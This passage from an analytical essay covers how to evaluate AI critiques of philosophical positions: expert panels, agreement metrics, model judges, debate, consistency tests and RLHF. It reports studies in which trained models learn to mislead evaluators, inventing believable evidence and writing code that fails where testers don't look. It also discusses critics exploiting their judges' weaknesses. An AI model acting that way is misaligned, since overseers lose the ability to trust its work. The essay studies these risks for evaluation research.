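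Dropping disputed items also hides disagreement. For law, surgery and Lojban, *FindTheFlaws* labelled a sentence as ambiguous when only one reviewer objected to it, and excluded such sentences when scoring models. That removed 890 of 4,843 sentences, or 18 per cent. This is reasonable for building an answer key, but a panel on conceptual questions that did the same would discard many of the cases that most need explaining, and a model's score on the rest would overstate its ability.

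### A design for 60 critiques

Suppose the organisers want to know whether a model's critiques in decision theory are as good as those of philosophers. They choose ten contested positions and collect two critiques of each from the model and two from philosophers outside the panel, for a total of 40. They use the model's first attempts rather than selecting its best, but they ask it for two different critiques of each position because models tend to repeat themselves. In Kim and colleagues' study, even different models made the same criticism in 21 per cent of the pairs compared, against 3 per cent for different humans.

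The other 20 critiques are planted. Each is paired with a short position that has a sound and a flawed version, and each rater sees ten sound versions and ten flawed ones. An editor who doesn't know the sources rewrites all 60 critiques to a similar length, and a second person checks the rewrites.

The panel has eight raters, four from each school, who have all done well on a sample of DTBench questions. They rate the 60 critiques independently, then rate ten of the contested ones again a month later. LMCA's raters took 5 to 15 minutes for a short item, and the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study averaged about seven minutes per rating. At LMCA's pace, each rater would need about 6 to 17.5 hours for all 70 ratings.

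| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| 70 ratings by each of eight raters | 47 to 140 |
| An hour of DTBench questions each | 8 |
| A four-hour discussion of the largest disagreements | 32 |
| Two outside experts checking both versions of the planted items | 7 to 20 |
| Total | 93 to 200 |

Writing and editing the critiques would take more time, but the total is still well under half of the 469 hours that Kim and colleagues' scientists spent.

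What the organisers could say depends on the result, starting with the planted items:

| Result | What it would justify saying |
|---|---|
| Raters score the planted critiques about the same whether or not the flaw is there | Nothing about the model, because the panel misses errors that anyone can verify |
| Raters pass that test, but their repeated ratings often differ by 0.3 or more | Single ratings mean little, though averages over many critiques may still be useful |
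| Raters pass both tests, and both schools score the model's critiques about as high as the philosophers' | Careful experts from both schools found no clear difference between this model and these philosophers |
| Both schools score the model's critiques clearly lower, or clearly higher | Experts find this model's critiques less damaging, or more damaging, than these philosophers' |
| Only one school scores the model's critiques highly | The model argues well from that school's premises, or repeats its standard objections |
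| The scores differ, but raters usually guessed the source correctly | The difference may partly reflect what raters expect of models |
| The schools agree only after the discussion | Either reasons or deference brought them together, and the written reasons may show which |

With only twenty critiques from each source, chance alone could easily produce a gap of nearly 0.2 between the model and the philosophers if the panel's average scores for individual critiques have a standard deviation of 0.3. A finding of no difference would therefore not rule out either side being better by that much. Adding raters would hardly help, because most of this uncertainty comes from which critiques were sampled. To halve it, the organisers would need about 80 critiques from each source. They could fit in some of the extra critiques by having each rater score only part of the set, as long as every critique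 still had raters from both schools.

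## Can fallible experts grade a critic that may be better than they are?

A well-designed panel can establish whether careful experts rate a model's critiques as highly as a philosopher's. But people want a critic partly because it might point out what experts miss. Using the experts' ratings as the standard makes the test circular, because a correct point that the experts don't recognize will count against the model. The ratings can show that a model matches the experts, but not whether a model that differs from them is better or worse.

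Expert mistakes penalize a model judge more than a critic. If the judge gives 0.9 to a critique that every expert wrongly gave 0.1, its score falls and nobody looks at its reasons. A critique contains its own reasons, so experts who would never have thought of a point may accept it once they read it. The critic loses deserved credit only when experts read a sound critique and still reject it.

### How agreement treats a better judge

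Suppose a panel and a model each decide whether 100 critiques are sound. The panel is right about 80 and the model about 95, and their mistakes are independent. On average, they are both right about 76 critiques and both wrong about 1, so they agree on 77. Of the 23 on which they disagree, the model is right about 19 and the panel about 4. The model is right in about 83 per cent of the disagreements, but under an agreement score all 23 count as the model's errors. A model that copied the panel perfectly would score 100 per cent, although it would be right about only 80 of the critiques.

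Agreement can still rank models correctly if their mistakes have nothing to do with the panel's. A model that is right with probability a then agrees with the panel with probability

0.8 × a + 0.2 × (1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6 × a

which rises as the model improves. A model that is always right agrees with the panel 80 per cent of the time. Any model that scores above 80 must share some of the panel's mistakes, though nobody can use this as a test without knowing how often the panel is right.

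The ranking can fail when some models share more of the panel's mistakes than others.

| Model judge | Critiques it is right about | Critiques on which it agrees with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the panel | 80 | 100 |
| Copies the panel but corrects 5 of its mistakes | 85 | 95 |
| Copies the panel but corrects 15 of its mistakes | 95 | 85 |
| Is always right | 100 | 80 |
| Makes 5 mistakes, unrelated to the panel's | 95 | 77 |
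| Makes 20 mistakes, unrelated to the panel's | 80 | 68 |

In the first four rows, every improvement lowers the score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this holds for yes-or-no tasks in general. If several models get every correctly labelled item right and differ only in how many mislabelled items they get right, scoring them against the reference labels ranks them exactly from worst to best.

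Dorner and colleagues also show a less extreme version with real models. Llama 3 70B answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When they used its answers as the key for the ten best models of mid-2024, the models' ranking changed a great deal but did not fully reverse. They cite earlier work in which a better classifier got right most of the items that a worse one did, plus some more. It is unknown whether the same holds for a strong model and a panel of philosophers.

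Even a judge that usually agrees with the truth can rank two models in the wrong order. If its yes-or-no verdicts are right 85 per cent of the time, its estimate of how often a model succeeds can be up to 15 percentage points too high or too low. The estimate could be too high for one model and too low for another, so without further assumptions, the ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if the models' true success rates differ by more than 30 points.

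### Correcting a weak judge with a few good labels

Researchers often have a cheap, biased judge and a few expensive labels that they trust. To estimate what proportion of a critic's critiques are sound, they can have the judge grade thousands of them and trusted experts grade a random 100. For each of the 100, they subtract the judge's verdict from the experts'. They then add the average of these differences to the judge's average over the large set. The resulting estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is.

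It still contains random error from the small sample, and the judge reduces that error only as far as its verdicts track the experts'. If the correlation between them is ρ, even unlimited verdicts from the judge are worth no more than multiplying the number of expert labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat this limit if the verdicts are yes-or-no, the expert labels come from a random sample, and the method treats the judge as a black box. They also show that if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its own task, then ρ² is at most a half and the multiplier is at most 2. With 100 trusted labels, such a judge can at best make the estimate as precise as 200 trusted labels alone would.

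The comparison assumes that judging and doing the task are about equally hard. If judging is easier and the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 4. In the tests on MMLU and a set of chatbot conversations, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two, often far below, except where a leading model judged a much weaker one. The theorem also applies to human judges such as crowdworkers.

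The formula gives an even lower figure for the counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote and then judged. Of the 300 comparisons between its verdict and a philosopher's, both accepted the counterexample in 84, both rejected it in 108, only the model accepted it in 96, and only the philosopher accepted it in 12. The correlation is about 0.39, so the multiplier is about 1.17. Any number of extra verdicts from Opus 4.5 would have been worth at most 17 more human verdicts for every 100 already collected. This estimate is rough because the 300 comparisons involve only 60 counterexamples.

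For conceptual critiques, the larger obstacle is that nobody has any labels known to be right, so a method that doubles the value of such labels does not help. Researchers can treat expert ratings as the trusted labels instead. The method will then correct the model judge where it departs from the experts, but any mistakes the experts share will remain.

### Using another model as the judge

A stronger model might be able to judge a critic that has become better than its human judges, but the two models may make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested how shared mistakes affect judging in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They had nine models decide, without an answer key, whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct. The questions came from a hard test covering 14 subjects. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions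 to measure each model's accuracy and how closely its answers resembled the judge's.

Like kappa, their similarity measure corrects for chance agreement, which here means the agreement expected from the two models' accuracy alone. It counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same.

Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, since more accurate models also scored higher. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B right 71 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67 per cent, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51 per cent to 41 per cent).

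The researchers also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers acknowledge that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and did not show that it causes the higher scores. Still, a judge from another company may not be independent. This matters for LMCA because it scores new critiques by having one model rate what another has written.

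Adding model judges, like adding experts, helps less if they share errors. *CARE* (2026) points out that methods for combining judges typically assume their errors are unrelated, and proposes estimating hidden influences that affect them all, such as a bias toward long or formal answers. This will be difficult for conceptual critiques because, as with experts, the ratings alone don't show whether agreement comes from a shared bias or a shared insight.

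A model trained on fallible labels can become more accurate than the model that produced them. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had specialised in the task. Across 15 tasks and 12 pairs of models, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, above the smaller models' 79.2 per cent. The gain was greater where the two models had made different mistakes.

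So a model trained on Cooper's ratings could in principle become a better judge than Cooper. Goel and colleagues could detect this kind of improvement because their tasks had answer keys, but on LMCA a model's score could stop rising even as its judgment improved beyond Cooper's.

### Is a good critique easier to recognise than to find?

The most promising answer to the circularity is that experts can often recognise a good critique they would not have found themselves. GiveWell's researchers, for example, accepted a model's point about malnourished children that they had not considered.

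Early experiments gave some support to this idea. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained a model to criticise summaries and showed its critiques to the people evaluating them. Recchia and colleagues report that the evaluators found about 50 per cent more flaws with the critiques than without them. They found more of both serious and minor flaws, in about the same time. They edited only 15.3 per cent of the model's critiques that they used. The model had learned from critiques by the same group of people, so it was helping them apply standards they already had. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues reported that model critics also help people catch bugs in model-written code.

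These results don't fully show that people recognise good critiques. An evaluator who copies a model's critique without editing it may have checked it or simply trusted it. Recchia and colleagues also note that the tasks were simple compared with problems that need expert knowledge. In their own work, programmers could usually tell whether an argument about a program was right but were much worse at identifying what was wrong with a bad one. The project behind LMCA relies on a similar gap between tasks. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* notes that writing out ideal reasoning is far more demanding for people than rating a critique. Ratings are therefore easier to collect, but experts can still get them wrong.

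A better critic can score higher even if experts recognise only some of its best critiques. Suppose a critic writes 60 sound critiques and 40 unsound ones, and experts accept 80 per cent of the sound ones and 20 per cent of the unsound ones, for a total of 56. An improved critic writes the same 60 sound critiques but replaces 30 of the unsound ones with subtle, sound ones. If experts accept half of the subtle ones, the total rises to 65, but if they accept only a tenth, it falls to 53.

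The improved critic will score higher as long as experts accept its subtle critiques more often than the unsound ones they replaced, in this case more than 20 per cent of the time, though the score will understate the improvement. This condition is most likely to fail when experts share a mistaken premise. For example, if philosophers assume that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for someone in particular, they may reject a sound critique of that premise and accept an unsound one that relies on it.

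A critic can outdo experts by finding more objections or by judging better how much each one matters. Experts are well placed to recognize the first advantage. If a critic finds a contradiction between two distant paragraphs of a long essay, it can show them both paragraphs. But if it correctly judges that a familiar thought experiment deserves much less weight than philosophers give it, it may have nothing comparable to show them.

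### Judging again after reading the reasons

Experts can also change their minds, so the standard could be what they would think after reading the critique carefully, hearing replies and taking as long as they needed, rather than their first verdict. The panel that was right about 80 of 100 critiques could, for example, look again at the 23 on which it disagreed with the better model, this time with the model's reasons.

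| What the panel does | Panel is right about | Better model agrees on | Copy of the old panel agrees on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all its verdicts | 80 | 77 | 100 |
| Changes only its 19 mistaken verdicts | 99 | 96 | 81 |
| Adopts the model's verdict every time | 95 | 100 | 77 |

If the experts change only their mistaken verdicts, the copy scores far below the better model, which gets almost exactly the credit it deserves. This avoids the circularity, because the panel has used the model to improve its standard and then applied that standard to both models. But experts who simply defer to the model produce a similar result, so a reader who saw only the scores of 96 and 100 could not tell which panel had thought about the reasons.

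The organisers could test whether experts are following the arguments or deferring to the model by giving the panel some persuasive reasons for verdicts that the organisers know to be wrong. Experts who are following the arguments should mostly keep their own verdicts, while those who are deferring will change theirs as often as before. The panel should also reread some critiques on which it agreed with the model, because rechecking only the disagreements favours the model.

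Researchers already use a version of this standard for tasks that have correct answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had groups of three to five readers establish the correct answers to questions about long texts without a time limit, and compared hurried readers' answers with those. For conceptual questions, nobody knows how much time is enough. After hours of discussion, LMCA's raters still disagreed about the person born without legs.

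Further reflection also isn't guaranteed to lead experts to the same view. Two groups of philosophers who read the same arguments in a different order might settle on different views, and each would regard its own as the considered one. A model could try to predict what experts would eventually think, which might save them years of work. But it would have learned from examples of people reflecting, so its predictions would repeat any mistakes that people regularly make.

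Judgement after reflection is therefore better evidence of soundness than a first rating, but it isn't what makes a critique sound.

### Letting a second model reply

An expert doesn't have to find every flaw in a critique alone. In debate, a method that Irving and others proposed in 2018, two models argue opposite sides and a less capable judge decides which is right. They hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, which would give the honest debater an advantage. For example, after Adeyemi reads the story of the dying sister, a second model might tell her that the man would be at fault even without a promise. She could then check this herself in a few seconds.

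Recchia and colleagues review the main experiments on debate. Khan and others trained debaters only to be persuasive, without showing them the right answers, and found that the debates still helped both people and weaker models identify correct answers. Michael and others found that people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single model. Kenton and others extended the tests to mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, with weaker models as judges, and debate generally did better than a single adviser. In two of these studies, judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more capable, which is encouraging if models are going to become more capable than their judges.

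But many of these experiments made the judge weaker artificially. For instance, the debaters could read a whole story, while the judge saw only the quotations they chose. A quotation can settle a dispute like that, but philosophers arguing about a critique usually already have the same texts. Recchia and colleagues add that, apart from one artificial set of logic problems, the material didn't include the locations of the errors. So the experiments could show that judges chose the right answer, but not whether they chose it because of a real flaw in the wrong one.

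In 2020, Barnes and others described a more basic difficulty called obfuscated arguments. A debater presents a long argument for a false conclusion, with a mistake somewhere that neither side can locate. Suppose the argument has 50 steps and the judge is 98 per cent confident in each. If the steps are independent, the probability that they are all correct is only about 36 per cent. The honest debater can say that the argument probably fails somewhere, but a dishonest one could say the same about a sound argument of that length, and in either case the judge has no particular step to examine.

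Debate may also reward the view that is easier to defend. Recchia and colleagues imagine a model that has to name the most likely next word in a document. Patterns it cannot explain may point fairly strongly to one word, while it has a much better argument for another. Similarly, Brandt feels that an uncle who promised to raise the girl behaves somewhat worse than one who did not, and he could be right without being able to explain why. He would probably lose a debate against an opponent as articulate as Costa.

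Researchers disagree about how serious the problem of obfuscated arguments is and how far it can be solved. For critiques of a paragraph or two, a second model's reply is likely to be useful, because there are few places where a flaw could go unnoticed. A reply will help much less with Newcomb's problem, where each side knows every step of the other's argument and rejects one of its premises.

### Checking consistency without experts

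Some mistakes can be found without an expert verdict. ACCoRD, the consistency test in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, checks a model's answers to conceptual questions for such mistakes. It contains nearly 14,000 model-generated requirements of 18 types, all of which call for probabilities or a ranking of preferences. Cooper and colleagues checked and approved 567 by hand, and only those count towards the index.

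ACCoRD doesn't require anyone to be wiser than the model. Even a model far better at ethics than any philosopher would be wrong to think A and B together more likely than A alone. In August 2026, the best scores on ACCoRD were well below perfect consistency, so the test can still expose errors in leading models. Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency on a set of questions as a good sign that one can't trust the model's reasoning about those questions by default.

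Consistency between writing and judging can also be checked. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures how often a model applies a concept in the same way when writing a text and when evaluating one. Claude Opus 4.5 did badly by a similar standard in the study of counterexamples. It accepted only 60 per cent of its own counterexamples, which shows, without any human verdict, that it was wrong about the other 40 per cent either as a critic or as a judge.

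A model can be consistent and still be wrong about important things. *BaRDa* (2023) defines consistency as the share of cases in which a model that believes the premises of an inference also believes its conclusion, and notes that this can be measured regardless of what the model believes. For example, someone who is certain that promises never bind anyone can hold perfectly consistent views about promises to the dead, the dying and the living.

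The more consistent of two models also isn't necessarily the more accurate. Suppose A and B are both true. One model gives A a probability of 0.90 and gives A and B together 0.92, which is incoherent because two claims can't be more probable together than one of them is alone. Another model gives 0.10 and 0.05, which is coherent but much further from the truth. Developers who trained models to be consistent could also achieve this easily by having the model hold to one simple doctrine and accept whatever follows from it. ACCoRD is therefore better for finding reasons to distrust a critic than for establishing that it deserves trust.

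### Training a critic to win approval

Developers may use experts' grades to train the critic as well as to assess it, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people evaluate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their evaluations, and the first model learns to produce outputs that get high predictions. This training can raise the critic's grades by making its critiques correct more often, but also by making its incorrect critiques more convincing.

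Wen and colleagues measured which of these happened. They trained one small model to answer questions about long texts and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They asked 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students experienced in programming, to judge outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The researchers, who knew the right answers, found that the evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while the models' correctness barely improved.

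| What training rewarded | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that earlier evaluators of the same task would approve | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Answers that chatbot users in general would prefer | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs that pass two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

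After the training in the top row, the readers made more errors than the 50 per cent that guessing between two answers would have produced. Neither group had put in less effort, since the readers used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The untrained question-answering model's errors were often easy to spot, for example because it argued first for one answer and then for the other. The trained one argued consistently for the wrong answer and invented more believable evidence for it. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read and that failed in places the students didn't check. In one case, its program passed every test a student wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58 per cent of the full set but failed the student's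 first test.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the original reward caused the problem, which is the most worrying part of the result for conceptual critiques, because nobody has a record of correctness to reward in their case.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger to a careful panel. Its raters had three minutes for texts averaging about 5,000 tokens, which is too little time to read them closely. An LMCA rater has the whole position and critique in front of her and can take half an hour. The trained models were also small ones from 2023, and being right might be easier for a stronger model than seeming right. But a stronger model might also be better at seeming right, and an expert who spends half an hour on a critique of a conceptual position still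 has no answer to check it against.

Suppose 30 of every 100 critiques a critic writes are sound, and experts accept 80 per cent of the sound ones and 20 per cent of the unsound ones. They accept 38 critiques, of which 24 are sound. Training then makes the unsound critiques more convincing, so that experts accept half of them, and changes nothing else. The share of critiques that experts accept rises from 38 to 59 per cent, but the share of accepted critiques that are sound falls from 63 to 41 per cent.

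Selection can produce the same effect without training. If a critic writes 20 versions of a critique and submits the one that a model judge rates highest, this favours versions that exploit the judge's weaknesses, even if no one intends it. If a judge gives a near-perfect rating to only 5 per cent of unsound critiques, the chance that at least one of 20 independent unsound attempts gets such a rating is still 64 per cent.

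Researchers on the LMCA project want to train models against judges like the Qwen model that learned from expert ratings. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, they expect this to be hard, because there are probably many ways to exploit a judge's weaknesses without reasoning better. The original Qwen model often overrated very poor model-written critiques, so training a critic against it would have done little to encourage good ones.

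Another approach is to train models to write answers that are easier to check. Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment on school mathematics in which Kirchner and others trained one model to write correct solutions, another to write convincing wrong ones, and a smaller one to tell them apart. The first model's solutions became easier to check than if it had been rewarded for correctness alone, though somewhat fewer were right. This training requires knowing which solutions are correct, so it can't be applied directly to contested positions. Developers could train on conceptual-looking problems with known answers and hope that the model's arguments about contested positions also become easier to check, but they would have no known answers to confirm this against.

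Experts can at least test for the effect that Wen and colleagues found. The critic would attack the same set of correct solutions to decision theory problems before and after training. Two comparable groups of experts, neither of which supplied the training ratings, would judge which attacks succeed, one group for each round. Since the solutions are correct, the experts are wrong whenever they accept an attack. If they accept more attacks after training, the critic has become better at persuading experts of false claims, and its higher ratings on contested positions deserve less trust.
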